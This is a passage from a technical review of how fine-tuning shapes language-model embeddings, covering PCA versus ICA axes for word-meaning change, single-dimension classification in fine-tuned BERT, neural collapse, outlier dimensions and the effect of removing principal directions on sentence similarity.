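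The two halves of the raw plot showed no obvious contrast for XLM-RoBERTa, but they did for XL-LEXEME. Aida and Bollegala report the same pattern in the raw dimensions outside the 50 they plotted, and on this basis they say that fine-tuning distributes the information across all dimensions. The PCA plots changed similarly after fine-tuning, but the ICA plots did not.

For each pair in the English WiC test set, they then kept the top 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 percent of the PCA or ICA axes, measured the Euclidean distance between the two vectors, and predicted "same meaning" if it fell below a cut-off. They varied the cut-off to compute an AUC. For SemEval-2020, they averaged the Euclidean distances between a word's earlier and later uses, then used this average to compute an AUC against the yes-or-no labels and a Spearman correlation with the degree of change. The paper plots these results as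 curves without a table of values, so the comparison below is in words.

| English test | Model | PCA axes compared with the full raw vector | ICA axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| WiC, AUC | XLM-RoBERTa | Slightly worse | Worse than both |
| WiC, AUC | XL-LEXEME | Equal with under 10% of axes | Worse than both |
| Change over time, AUC | XLM-RoBERTa | Better with the top 5–20% | Worse than both |
| Change over time, AUC | XL-LEXEME | Equal | Worse than both |
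| Degree of change, Spearman | XLM-RoBERTa | Better with the top 10% | Worse |
| Degree of change, Spearman | XL-LEXEME | Equal with the top 10% | Worse |

The WiC result for a tenth of the PCA axes held broadly across the other datasets. These cover German, French, Italian, Arabic, Russian and Chinese, as well as English paired with each of ten languages, some of them among those six. On changes in word meaning over time, German resembled English, but Swedish and Latin did not. The ICA axes worked well in those two languages.

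PCA preserves distances when all the axes are kept, so any gap in the table between PCA and the raw vector must come from dropping axes. Some of the difference before and after fine-tuning could also come from how the vectors were averaged. If the XLM-RoBERTa vectors averaged only the target word's subword tokens, while the XL-LEXEME vectors averaged the whole sentence, the comparison would mix the effects of training and averaging.

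### How all dimensions and a tenth of the axes can both be right

The claim about all dimensions refers to the raw vector, while the match with a tenth of the axes refers to PCA. Suppose a False pair differs by 1 on each of the top 102 principal axes and by nothing on the other 922, for a squared distance of 102. In raw coordinates, a typical rotation spreads that squared distance over all 1,024 dimensions, about 0.1 for each, so the pair differs by around 0.3 on a typical raw dimension. The difference would therefore appear in nearly every raw dimension but in only a tenth of the principal axes.

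A keep-only test shows that the top tenth of the PCA axes suffices, but in real embeddings the other nine tenths might repeat the same information. Aida and Bollegala did not report how well those remaining axes perform alone, which would show whether the information sits only in the top 102 directions or is repeated across many.

The match may also be weaker evidence about meaning than it seems. The average squared distance between two randomly chosen embeddings is exactly twice the total variance. If the top tenth of the axes held 90 percent of the variance, they would retain 90 percent of that average squared distance, and nearly any test based on distance would give much the same result as with the full embeddings, whatever it measured. WiC is a somewhat harder test because both vectors in a pair belong to the same word. Directions that mainly separate one word from another contribute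 little to the difference between those vectors, so the top axes could have captured a lot of variance and still failed. Their success in XL-LEXEME suggests that fine-tuning made the differences between uses of a word one of the larger sources of variation.

The paper's summary also combines results from two tasks when it says that a few axes hold the information before fine-tuning and all dimensions hold it afterwards. The claim about the model before fine-tuning is based on the test of change over time, where a few PCA axes of XLM-RoBERTa beat the full vector. On WiC, however, the paper concludes that axes sensitive to meaning emerge during fine-tuning. The results therefore do not show that a fixed body of information spread from a few dimensions to many. A better description is that contrastive training made distinctions of meaning large enough to detect in any coordinates, and that PCA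 can gather most of the useful part into about a hundred axes.

### Why a few axes did better before fine-tuning

It may seem odd that discarding 80 to 95 percent of the axes improved XLM-RoBERTa's detection of change over time. The explanation probably lies in how averaged distance responds to irrelevant variety. If A and B are a word's earlier and later uses, the average squared distance between them splits exactly into

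‖μ_A − μ_B‖² + V_A + V_B,

where μ_A and μ_B are the average vectors for the two periods and V_A and V_B are the total variances within each. Only the first term measures a shift in the word's average use. The other two are also large for a word that simply turns up in many kinds of sentence. Aida and Bollegala averaged unsquared distances, which don't split so neatly but have the same weakness.

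The table gives invented numbers for a changed word and for a stable word with more varied contexts.

| Part of the averaged squared distance | Changed word | Stable word |
|---|---|---|
| Shift between periods, top axes | 6 | 0 |
| Variety within periods, top axes | 20 | 20 |
| Variety within periods, other axes | 30 | 40 |
| Full vector | 56 | 60 |
| Top axes only | 26 | 20 |

The stable word wrongly ranks as more changed than the other word when the full vectors are compared, but not when only the top axes are used. Averaging over more sentences wouldn't correct the full-vector ranking, because the variety is a lasting property of each word, not a sampling error.

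This would also explain why XL-LEXEME showed no gain. Its training pulls together sentences that use a word in the same sense, however else they differ, so there should be less irrelevant variation left to discard. It is less clear why the gain didn't appear on WiC. Replacing geometry with aviation changes nearly all the surrounding vocabulary, which may show up along high-variance directions. WiC pairs, however, are short dictionary examples, and the information that distinguishes their senses may lie partly in a pre-trained model's lower-variance components.

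The top 5, 10 and 20 percent of axes may also have done better than the full vector by chance, since the test used only 37 words and scored several cut-offs on the same labels. That all three did better is only mildly reassuring, because each set contains the one before it. The WiC sample is much larger. An AUC of 0.75 on 1,400 pairs would have a margin of error of about 0.03 either way, so we can be more confident that PCA and raw vectors perform almost equally there.

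### Whether PCA beats ICA on this task

Aida and Bollegala conclude that PCA is better than ICA at finding axes that respond to changes in meaning. They suspect that ICA is good at isolating topics but worse at finding task-specific axes that combine several kinds of information. Their ICA procedure did perform worse with Euclidean distance, but this doesn't show that its axes are worse, because unlike PCA, the procedure rescales the data, rotates the axes again, and sorts them by skewness.

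Wherever ICA with 100 percent of the axes performs worse than the raw vector, the rescaling alone causes the drop. In XL-LEXEME, the useful variation seems to lie in the large components, which rescaling shrinks relative to the rest. The comparison has no whitened-PCA control, so it is unclear how much of ICA's deficit at smaller cut-offs comes from the rescaling.

At smaller cut-offs, sorting by skewness is a further handicap because it favours axes for rare topics. A set of 102 such axes may include one that separates aircraft from geometry but none that separates a river bed from a bed in a house. For most WiC pairs, the selected axes would then capture little of the difference that matters, even if each axis had a clear meaning. Skewness does not measure how useful an axis is for the task, so the sorting rule is a serious weakness in Aida and Bollegala's headline comparison. A fairer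 test would rank both sets of axes by their usefulness on separate training pairs.

Sample size may also matter. The English WiC test set contains 2,800 sentences. If Aida and Bollegala fitted the axes on those sentences alone, ICA had to estimate a rotation with 523,776 free parameters from about 2.9 million numbers. Whitening also divides by the square root of each variance, and fewer than three sentences per dimension give poor estimates of the smallest variances. PCA's leading components are much easier to estimate.

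*SCDTour* compares plain PCA with PCA applied after ICA on GloVe, an older kind of embedding with one fixed vector per word. ICA rescales every axis to the same variance and removes correlations, so the later PCA has almost nothing to rank by and its choice of directions is close to arbitrary. With 20 dimensions, plain PCA was better at sorting words into categories (0.49 to 0.42), but PCA after ICA was much better on word similarity (0.39 to 0.23). With 100 dimensions, PCA after ICA still scored higher on similarity (0.53 to 0.48). Rescaling can evidently help or hurt depending on the task, so a better result for plain PCA on one task doesn't show that it is better in general.

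The Swedish and Latin results support the same conclusion, but only weakly. Aida and Bollegala attribute PCA's failure in these languages to too little Swedish text in pre-training and no Latin in the fine-tuning data. The Swedish explanation is hard to reconcile with XL-LEXEME's score of 0.754, which almost matches its English score. XL-LEXEME's fine-tuning data contain no Swedish either, and Cassotti and colleagues suggest that the model benefited from Danish and Norwegian. Another fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa in *Multilinguality Does not Make Sense* (2025), trained on several languages, reached 0.801 on Swedish. XL-LEXEME clearly represents Swedish word meaning well enough. Possibly the largest components of its Swedish vectors reflect something irrelevant, in which case ICA's rescaling would help by shrinking them.

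For Latin, the full XL-LEXEME vector has no measurable relation to the human scores. Cassotti and colleagues cite the scarcity of Latin in pre-training, the lack of related languages in the fine-tuning data, and the distance between ancient and later Latin. With 40 target words, a ranking unrelated to the human one will have a correlation with it between about −0.31 and 0.31 in 95 percent of cases, so a modest correlation for some subset of ICA axes could easily be luck.

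### The missing random control and later work

Aida and Bollegala compared the top PCA axes with the full vector and with ICA, but not with the same number of raw dimensions drawn at random. That comparison matters because Takeshita and colleagues found that text embeddings can still work well after many randomly chosen dimensions are removed. If 102 random coordinates of XL-LEXEME did nearly as well as 102 principal axes, the result would be evidence of redundancy and only weak evidence that PCA had found the right directions.

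The closest thing to a replication, *Rethinking Metrics for Lexical Semantic Change Detection* (Goworek and Dubossarsky, 2026), includes such a control. Goworek and Dubossarsky tested XL-LEXEME, XLM-RoBERTa and several other encoders on benchmarks in seven languages, comparing full vectors with PCA axes and with randomly chosen raw dimensions. In the main comparison they kept only about 4 to 11 axes or dimensions per word on average, depending on the language. They also fitted PCA separately for each word and used cosine distance, so their numbers don't transfer directly to Aida and Bollegala's experiment.

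With the usual average over all cross-period pairs, XL-LEXEME scored 0.635 on full vectors and did worse with either kind of reduction. Another common score, the cosine distance between the average earlier use and the average later use, had correlations close to zero under PCA for every encoder. Goworek and Dubossarsky leave the cause open, but centring would be enough to cause this. PCA here subtracts the mean of one word's uses in both periods, which puts the two period averages on exactly opposite sides of the origin and makes the cosine distance between them 2 for every word, changed or not. Centring also affects the average over all pairs, though less completely. It does not change Euclidean distance, so these failures are not evidence against Aida and Bollegala.

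Goworek and Dubossarsky's own measures held up much better. One of them matches each use with its closest counterpart in the other period and averages the distances. For "plane", a later sentence about an aircraft has no close match among earlier sentences about surfaces, so it raises the average. With a variant that allows each use only one partner, XL-LEXEME scored 0.694 with PCA and somewhere above 0.643 with full vectors, so PCA added at most about 0.05. For general multilingual encoders with no fine-tuning on word meaning, PCA raised the score from around 0.40 to 0.526. This agrees with Aida and Bollegala's finding that discarding axes helps the pre-trained model more than the fine-tuned one, although the centring may explain part of the gain here as well.

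The results for random dimensions are harder to explain by fine-tuning. Averaged over all encoders and languages, the closest-match scores were similar with full vectors, PCA axes and random raw dimensions, and they stayed near 0.40 until only four dimensions were left. Most of those encoders had never been fine-tuned to distinguish word meanings. So, at least for this task, usable information seems to be spread widely over the raw dimensions before such fine-tuning. Aida and Bollegala's plots may show that fine-tuning made the information more visible in each dimension, but they can't show that fine-tuning spread it out.

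*Tracking Temporal Dynamics of Vector Sets with Gaussian Process* (2025) also uses XL-LEXEME embeddings, reducing their 1,024 dimensions to two principal components before tracking words across time periods. It includes only words already labelled as changed, so it can't show whether two components would separate changed words from stable ones.

In *SCDTour*, Aida and Bollegala revisited the choice of axes, using 200-dimensional English vectors with one vector per word and period. They measured an axis's importance by how much benchmark performance dropped when they deleted it, then placed ICA axes with similar meanings or similar importance next to each other and merged neighbours. With 20, 50 or 100 merged axes, the method ranked changed words better than either PCA or ICA. This rule is more sensible than skewness, and the result implies that ICA's axes already held usable information about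 change. However, because the importance scores come from the same benchmark, part of the advantage may reflect fitting to its 37 words. The experiments also don't use a fine-tuned language model, and Aida and Bollegala leave contextual embeddings to future work.

All the evidence about fine-tuning in the original experiment comes from one pre-trained model and one fine-tuned version of it. The many test languages don't add independent cases, because the same two models produced all the vectors. *Multilinguality Does not Make Sense* describes versions of XLM-RoBERTa that were each fine-tuned on a single language. Their Spearman scores on change in English word meaning range from 0.436 after training on Hindi to 0.772 after training on English. Repeating the rotations on those versions would show whether the number of useful PCA axes varies with the quality of the fine-tuning. Showing that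 the pattern extends beyond XLM-RoBERTa would require a different pre-trained model.

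## Why fine-tuned classifiers can work with a handful of directions

XL-LEXEME needed about a hundred principal axes to match its full vector on word meaning. But a model fine-tuned to choose among a few fixed labels can need far fewer, and sometimes a single raw dimension does as well as the whole embedding. *Emergent Properties of Finetuned Language Representation Models* (Matton and de Oliveira, 2019) showed this with the smaller BERT, whose CLS vector has 768 numbers. The model was fine-tuned separately on IMDB (favourable and unfavourable film reviews), AG News (articles on four topics) and DBpedia (encyclopaedia entries in fourteen categories).

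### Keep-only tests on BERT

To choose dimensions, Matton and de Oliveira trained a linear classifier on each of the 768 coordinates alone and kept the coordinate that scored best in cross-validation on the training set. They then added coordinates one at a time, each time choosing the one that helped most alongside those already chosen. The accuracies below are percentages on separate test sets. For the pre-trained rows, they left BERT's weights unchanged and trained only the linear classifier.

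| Dataset | Version of BERT | All 768 dimensions | Best 1 | Best 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (2 labels) | Pre-trained | 88.0 | 67.0 | 77.4 |
| IMDB (2 labels) | Fine-tuned | 93.7 | 93.7 | 93.8 |
| AG News (4 labels) | Pre-trained | 90.4 | 43.5 | 70.3 |
| AG News (4 labels) | Fine-tuned | 94.7 | 83.6 | 94.3 |
| DBpedia (14 labels) | Pre-trained | 99.02 | 17.67 | 53.67 |
| DBpedia (14 labels) | Fine-tuned | 99.33 | 60.9 | 99.0 |

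After fine-tuning, a single dimension is as accurate as all 768 on IMDB. On AG News, keeping only five lowers accuracy by 0.4 points, or about 30 extra errors in 7,600 articles. The drop on DBpedia is also small, from 99.33 to 99.0, but it raises the number of errors from about 470 to roughly 700 in 70,000 entries.

The pre-trained rows show that BERT already encoded most of this information. On DBpedia, fine-tuning raised accuracy by only 0.31 points with the full embedding but by 45 points with the five best dimensions, so it mainly made existing information available from a few dimensions.

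Other coordinates also carry task information. When Matton and de Oliveira scored every dimension of the fine-tuned IMDB model separately, about 7 percent of them (about 54 dimensions) were more than 93 percent accurate, though only one exceeded 93.6 percent. A single dimension is therefore enough to classify a review, but the information is also redundant, since dozens of dimensions would each do almost as well.

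Part of the redundancy may come from dropout, which Matton and de Oliveira applied to the CLS vector during fine-tuning. Dropout set each coordinate to zero at random 10 percent of the time. A classifier that relied on one coordinate would regularly lose it, which favours storing the same information in several coordinates. They did not train a version without dropout, so how much dropout contributed is unknown.

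A single direction spread across many dimensions could produce the same pattern. Suppose fine-tuning pushes the two class averages apart along a direction with random weights on the 768 dimensions, and each dimension also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. For 7 percent of the dimensions to reach 93 percent accuracy alone, the averages would have to be about 45 standard deviations apart. A classifier using the full embedding would then make almost no errors, but the real one misclassifies 6.3 percent of reviews. If this account is roughly right, BERT must place those reviews near the wrong average, where most dimensions give the same wrong answer. That would explain why so many single dimensions score just below 93.7 percent.

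Matton and de Oliveira also fitted PCA, which uses no labels, to the embeddings of Wikipedia sentences. In the pre-trained model, the resulting components did worse than PCA components fitted to the task's own texts but better than randomly chosen raw dimensions. In the fine-tuned models, the top five components came within 0.004 percentage points of the full set on IMDB, a difference of one review in 25,000. The gap was 0.35 points on AG News and 1.05 on DBpedia, where using 25 components reduced it to 0.02. Fine-tuning seems to have made the task's distinctions a leading source of variation in the embeddings of text in general.

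### Why training on K labels favours K − 1 directions

The classifier's arithmetic suggests why so few directions are enough. Let h be a text's embedding, w_k the row of classifier weights for label k, p_k the probability that the classifier gives that label, and y the correct label. The change in h that lowers the loss fastest is in the direction

w_y − Σ p_k w_k = Σ p_k (w_y − w_k).

The gradient of the loss with respect to an embedding h is a combination of differences between the classifier's weight rows. With K labels there are K rows, which have at most K − 1 linearly independent differences. With two labels, the loss therefore pushes every embedding one way or the other along a single line, w₁ − w₂, however many dimensions the embedding has. But training changes h only indirectly, through weights that all texts share, so embeddings also move in other directions.

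The push weakens once a text is on the correct side, but it does not stop. With two labels, the loss is 0.0067 when the correct label's score leads by 5 and 0.000045 when it leads by 10. Training can therefore keep separating the classes long after it has eliminated the errors.

In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained 480 image classifiers for 300 or 350 passes through the data, well past the point where they labelled almost every training image correctly. The embeddings within each class moved closer to the class average. The class averages, measured from their common centre, approached equal lengths and equal angles from one another. The classifier's weight rows lined up with these averages, so the class with the highest score came to be the one with the nearest average. They named this neural collapse,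 which is unrelated to "model collapse", described in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) as a failure of generative models caught in a self-consuming feedback loop.

For three labels, the class averages end up at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Up to scale and rotation, they are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), with every other coordinate zero. Any two are 120 degrees apart, so the cosine between them is −0.5. The averages have a variance of 0.5 along both axes of the plane, so PCA finds two equally large components and its choice of axes within the plane is arbitrary. With K labels, the cosine between any two averages is −1/(K − 1). Two labels give opposite points, four give the corners of a tetrahedron, and fourteen give averages about 94 degrees apart in 13 dimensions.

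Some of this geometry is automatic, even in an untrained network, because any K points add up to zero once centred and so fit into K − 1 dimensions. Abrahao (2026) proves in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* that if the centred averages have equal lengths, the mean cosine between them is exactly −1/(K − 1), however they are arranged. A mean cosine near that value is therefore not evidence of equal angles, and Abrahao withdraws his earlier claims that relied on it. The substantial part of neural collapse is that variation within each class shrinks, which leaves almost all the variance in those K − 1 directions.

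### How well BERT fits the theory

Matton and de Oliveira, writing a year before Papyan and colleagues, made a measurement that is relevant to the theory. They divided each principal component's share of the variance after fine-tuning by the share of the component with the same rank before fine-tuning. They then counted how many of the leading components had kept or increased their share.

| Dataset | Labels (K) | Directions under neural collapse (K − 1) | Leading components that held or grew |
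|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| AG News | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| DBpedia | 14 | 13 | 13 |

Matton and de Oliveira took these counts as a sign that the embedding's natural dimensionality is close to the number of labels, K. The counts fit K − 1 slightly better, matching it exactly in two of the three datasets. Three datasets are too few to choose between K and K − 1, but the rise in the count from 1 to 13 along with the number of labels is unlikely to be a coincidence.

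The changes are less impressive in size. On IMDB, the first component's share of the variance grew by a factor of only 1.25. If the embeddings had collapsed completely, that component would now hold all the variance, so it would have had to hold 80 percent before fine-tuning. The variance was also measured on Wikipedia sentences, most of which are not film reviews, so we have no particular reason to expect them to cluster tightly around two points.

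The keep-only scores are another sign that collapse was incomplete. Under complete collapse, all entries in a category would have the same value on any given raw dimension, and the fourteen categories would almost certainly have fourteen different values. A linear classifier could then identify every category from one dimension. If x is an entry's value on that dimension and m_k is the value for category k, the classifier could give each category the score 2m_k x − m_k², which is highest for the category whose value is closest to x. The best single dimension of the DBpedia model was only 60.9 percent accurate, so the categories still overlap there. Even so, that is far above the roughly 14 percent accuracy that would come from only separating one category from the rest. Because one dimension can distinguish many categories, the success of five dimensions is not evidence that the classes occupy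 only five directions.

Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, list four conditions under which one would normally expect neural collapse:

- There are at most d + 1 classes, where d is the number of dimensions.
- The classes are equally common.
- Very similar embeddings do not have different labels.
- Training continues past zero error.

Matton and de Oliveira's datasets meet the first two conditions, and at least roughly the third. Their training doesn't meet the fourth, since they used held-out data to stop early and all their models converged in under four passes. Partial collapse could still have occurred, because *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) describes collapse as a gradual process that begins before the training error reaches zero.

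The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights, also matters. Papyan and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves the weights in proportion to the gradient, whereas Matton and de Oliveira used AdamW, which rescales the step for each weight separately. *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (Zhao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared optimisers in more than 3,900 training runs on small image models and found that AdamW does not produce the full pattern. In one representative comparison, the paper's measure of how far the classifier's weights were from lining up with the class averages fell by 45 percent under AdamW and by 80 percent under Adam, a closely related optimiser. The spread within classes, relative to the distance between them, still fell by 97 percent under AdamW. AdamW is therefore not a serious objection,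 because the number of directions the task occupies depends on this spread.

In a more direct check, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, fine-tuned the same size of BERT to detect toxic comments and to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They saw no strong sign that the spread within classes was vanishing, even after more than three times the usual number of steps. However, their feature vectors had 168,960 and 98,304 numbers, which are 220 and 128 times the 768 in a single token's vector, so they apparently measured the vectors at all token positions together. Training a classifier that reads only the CLS vector does not directly push the vectors at other positions to collapse, so the CLS vector could have collapsed considerably without much effect on their measure.

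The theory also predicts less about new texts than about training texts, and Matton and de Oliveira scored their classifiers on new texts. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) shows an image classifier whose embeddings collapse on the training images but not on new ones. Later work such as *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025) extends the theory to BERT's architecture, but a few passes of fine-tuning may not come near the best possible arrangement.

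Partial collapse seems to best describe the fine-tuned BERT models, and it would also explain why the pre-trained model is so different. In pre-training, BERT predicts hidden tokens by choosing among tens of thousands of classes, some more common than others. Wu and Papyan explain that the closely related task of predicting the next token violates all four conditions. They found that larger and longer-trained next-token models moved some way towards collapse, but these models had at most 205 million parameters and were trained on simple children's stories. Abrahao found that in 13 of 14 other pre-trained next-token models, 79 to 91 percent of the variance was among contexts followed by the same token. The exception, at 69 percent, was a version of GPT-2 with unusual geometry. Abrahao argues that this variation stores context the model needs to make predictions. A sentiment classifier only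 has to output one of two labels, so fine-tuning can shrink much of that variation.

### One outlier dimension in eight models

Matton and de Oliveira used the labels to search for the best dimension. In *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023) asked whether one could just take the dimension with the highest variance. They fine-tuned eight models on five tasks with two labels each: whether a film review is positive or negative (SST-2), whether a passage answers a question (QNLI), whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), and whether two sentences (MRPC) or two questions (QQP) mean the same thing.

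The classification rule was a single cut-off on the value of one dimension. They used 500 training sentences to find the dimension with the highest variance and its mean. They then tried cut-offs from 50 below the mean to 50 above it, in steps of 0.5, and kept the one that best separated the two labels in the training data. They repeated the procedure for every other dimension. The table gives accuracies in percent, averaged over the five tasks.

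| Model | Full embedding | Highest-variance dimension | Best single dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 83.58 | 69.43 | 82.21 |
| ALBERT | 85.38 | 80.13 | 83.67 |
| DistilBERT | 80.48 | 63.94 | 76.62 |
| RoBERTa | 88.17 | 71.21 | 87.66 |
| GPT-2 | 81.90 | 79.66 | 79.91 |
| Pythia-70M | 76.23 | 65.84 | 67.60 |
| Pythia-160M | 80.06 | 74.71 | 76.24 |
| Pythia-410M | 84.69 | 75.02 | 81.88 |

Rudman and colleagues report that keeping only the highest-variance dimension lowers accuracy by an average of 2.85 percent for GPT-2 and 19.23 percent for RoBERTa. These losses are relative to the accuracy with all dimensions, which can make them look small. On MRPC, for example, GPT-2 falls from 78.92 to 74.08 percent, a relative loss of 6.13 percent. But always guessing the more common label scores 68.38 percent, so GPT-2 loses almost half of its advantage over guessing.

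In the last column, RoBERTa's best single dimension comes within about half a point of its full embedding, closer than GPT-2's. Both models have a raw dimension that is nearly sufficient by itself, but in RoBERTa it is usually not the one with the highest variance. The same is true of BERT on QNLI, where using only the largest outlier loses 22.66 percent, while using only the fifth-largest loses 0.56 percent.

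A dimension's variance was still a useful guide to its accuracy. In BERT, the best dimension was at the 97th percentile of variance on average, or among the top 25 or so. Accuracy and variance were strongly correlated in nearly all models on SST-2, QNLI and QQP, and less strongly on RTE and MRPC. The grid of cut-offs may exaggerate the correlation. If a dimension's values span less than half a unit, the mean is the only cut-off on the grid that divides them. This puts low-variance dimensions at a disadvantage when one label is more common.

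The best-dimension scores are probably too high if Rudman and colleagues chose each dimension on the same validation data they used to score it. The highest of 768 noisy scores will usually include some luck, which may account for some of the seven cases in which one dimension beat the whole embedding. Every accuracy reported for Pythia-410M in these tests is a multiple of 1/128, so its scores may rest on as few as 128 judgements per task, too few to take a difference of two or three points seriously.

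Rudman and colleagues count a dimension as an outlier if its variance is at least five times the average. The outliers of the pre-trained models persisted through fine-tuning, and GPT-2's top three remained the same. But most of BERT's outliers after fine-tuning were new. BERT had 2 outliers before fine-tuning, and 62 dimensions were outliers in at least one run afterwards. The later count pools five tasks and four random seeds, so a single fine-tuned model may have far fewer. The average variance of BERT's largest outlier rose from 0.10 to 4.87.

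A wide gap between two classes along a dimension increases that dimension's variance, as the worked example with 1,024 dimensions showed. Some of BERT's new outliers may therefore be outliers only because they separate the labels, which would make it less surprising that they encode the task. The GPT-2 result is more interesting because large outliers that existed before fine-tuning came to encode the label.

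Studies define outlier dimensions differently, so they may not be describing the same ones. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) counts a dimension as an outlier only if its parameters are unusually large across the layers and disabling it greatly reduces accuracy. *BERT Busters* (2021) had already found such drops in accuracy in several models. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) look for dimensions whose values are extreme for at least half of all inputs. A dimension with the value 40 for every text could meet this definition, even though its variance would be zero.

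### Why a transformer's raw axes are not arbitrary

Individual raw dimensions stand out, which is odd because nothing in the architecture singles out the residual stream's axes. If training didn't favor any axes either, a typical feature would spread over all of them, with a weight of around 1/√768, or 0.036, on each coordinate of BERT's embedding. Researchers call axes privileged whether the architecture or training makes them stand out.

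Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested for this with kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are. They treated the coordinates of one token's vector as a sample of numbers and computed

average of (x − mean)⁴ ÷ variance².

Kurtosis should be about 3, as for a Gaussian distribution, if features point in random directions. For a vector of 768 numbers with a single huge entry, it is almost 768. In a model with 200 million parameters, kurtosis was far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

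They then looked for the cause of the heavy tails. One possibility was layer normalisation, which rescales each coordinate by its own learned factor, but the heavy tails remained when they replaced it with a version that has one factor for all coordinates. To test whether rounding error was responsible, they trained models that applied fixed random rotations whenever a layer read from the residual stream or wrote to it. These models performed as well as the original, and the kurtosis of their residual streams was about 3, so the model evidently doesn't need privileged axes to work well. By elimination, they tentatively concluded that the cause was Adam, the optimiser from which AdamW derives.

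Adam divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. Suppose the first gradient for two weights is (3, 1). SGD moves them in the ratio 3 to 1, which is the direction of steepest descent. Adam's first step moves both by the same amount. If we rotate the axes so that the same gradient becomes (3.16, 0), Adam's first step also follows the direction of steepest descent. Adam's path therefore depends on the coordinate system, unlike SGD's.

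Later experiments strongly support this explanation. In *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus trained the same 12-million-parameter model to the same loss with Adam and with SGD. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) passed 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD, which needed about 16 times as many steps. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) found a kurtosis of 140 with Adam and about 3 with SGD in small GPT-2 models. They also built a version of Adam that computes its statistics in randomly rotated coordinates, which removed the outliers without hurting performance.

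How Adam produces outliers is less clear, and Caples and Neuhaus list the exact mechanism as an open question. Adam seems to benefit from the raw axes. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) reports that Adam trains worse when all the parameters are randomly rotated together, though rotating each layer separately does less harm. *S2D* (2026) reviews this evidence and distinguishes the directions that dominate a model's activations, which carry meaning, from their extreme magnitudes, which are mostly a by-product of optimisation.

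Privileged axes can explain why a few raw dimensions are so large before fine-tuning, and why the same ones recur across tasks. They are not needed to explain why one dimension is enough for IMDB, because a wide enough gap between the classes shows up on many axes in any coordinate system. Randomly rotating the fine-tuned embeddings and repeating the search for the best single axis would be a simple way to test how much the single-dimension results depend on the raw axes. Neither Matton and de Oliveira nor Rudman and colleagues report this control, so the extent of that dependence is unknown.

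### Two labels and small models

A task with two labels is the easiest case for a single dimension, because the average embeddings for the two labels differ along only one direction. In Matton and de Oliveira's experiments, the best single dimension did steadily worse as the number of labels rose. All five of Rudman and colleagues' tasks have two labels, which they name as a limitation. Contrastive training has no fixed list of labels, so K − 1 can't be used to predict the number of directions for sentence encoders or XL-LEXEME.

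Rudman and colleagues also tested only small models, with at most 410 million parameters, and they leave open whether outliers store task information in much larger ones. Macocco and colleagues studied models of about 7 to 14 billion parameters, but only pre-trained ones, and only on next-token prediction. When they kept only the 24 outlier dimensions of OLMo2-13B's final layer and set the rest to zero, accuracy was 7.4 percent, compared with 52.1 percent for the full model. In most of the eight models, keeping the outliers gave far higher accuracy than keeping the same number of random dimensions, which gave less than 0.1 percent. However, the higher accuracy came mainly from predicting very common tokens such as "the".

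A few dimensions can implement a crude rule in a large model, but they fall far short of replacing the full vector on a task with tens of thousands of possible answers. If some outliers keep this role after fine-tuning, that may be one reason the largest outlier often predicts the label poorly. Recent work on neural collapse does not fill the gap either. Zhao and colleagues used small image models, Hill and colleagues used BERT, and Abrahao used language models without task-specific fine-tuning.

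## What happens when dimensions are removed

A fine-tuned BERT can classify film reviews as favourable or unfavourable using a single raw dimension. This result doesn't show how much worse the model would perform without its best dimensions, or whether something similar holds for tasks with no fixed list of labels. In *How Does Fine-tuning Affect the Geometry of Embedding Space*, Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021) tested the effect of removing dimensions on one such task, judging how similar two sentences are.

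### Removing the strongest directions

The experiment used the STS-Benchmark dataset, in which people rated sentence pairs from 0 to 5. Each sentence's embedding was the average of its word vectors from BERT or RoBERTa. A model's score was the Spearman correlation between its cosine similarities and the ratings, multiplied by 100. Fine-tuning followed Reimers and Gurevych's set-up, in which one network processes both sentences and training adjusts their cosine similarity. The embeddings were then centred, PCA was fitted to them, and the directions with either the most or the least variance were deleted.

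| Directions removed (of 768) | BERT, pre-trained | BERT, fine-tuned | RoBERTa, pre-trained | RoBERTa, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.14 | 84.41 | 33.99 | 81.08 |
| None, but centred | 59.70 | 84.94 | 37.66 | 81.34 |
| 12 strongest | 69.20 | 82.14 | 65.99 | 79.71 |
| 100 weakest | not reported | 84.93 | not reported | 81.66 |
| 700 weakest | not reported | 82.93 | not reported | 78.59 |

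The deletions also involve centring, so the centred scores are the fair baseline. In pre-trained BERT, the score rises from 54.14 to 69.20. Centring adds 5.56 points, and deleting 12 directions adds the other 9.50. In fine-tuned BERT, deleting 12 directions lowers the score by 2.80 points, so the strongest directions interfered with the task before fine-tuning and contributed to it afterwards.

Information about similarity evidently exists in both the strong and the weak directions of the fine-tuned embeddings, much like the copies of the verdict in the hypothetical embedding with 100 dimensions. Rajaee and Pilehvar's conclusion that the fine-tuned models "heavily rely on a few top directions" therefore seems too strong. The 68 strongest directions of fine-tuned BERT nearly suffice on their own, with a score of 82.93. But the 756 directions left after deleting the top 12 score 82.14, so those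 12 are hardly essential. In RoBERTa, removing the 700 weakest directions lowers the score by 2.75 points, while removing the 12 strongest lowers it by 1.63.

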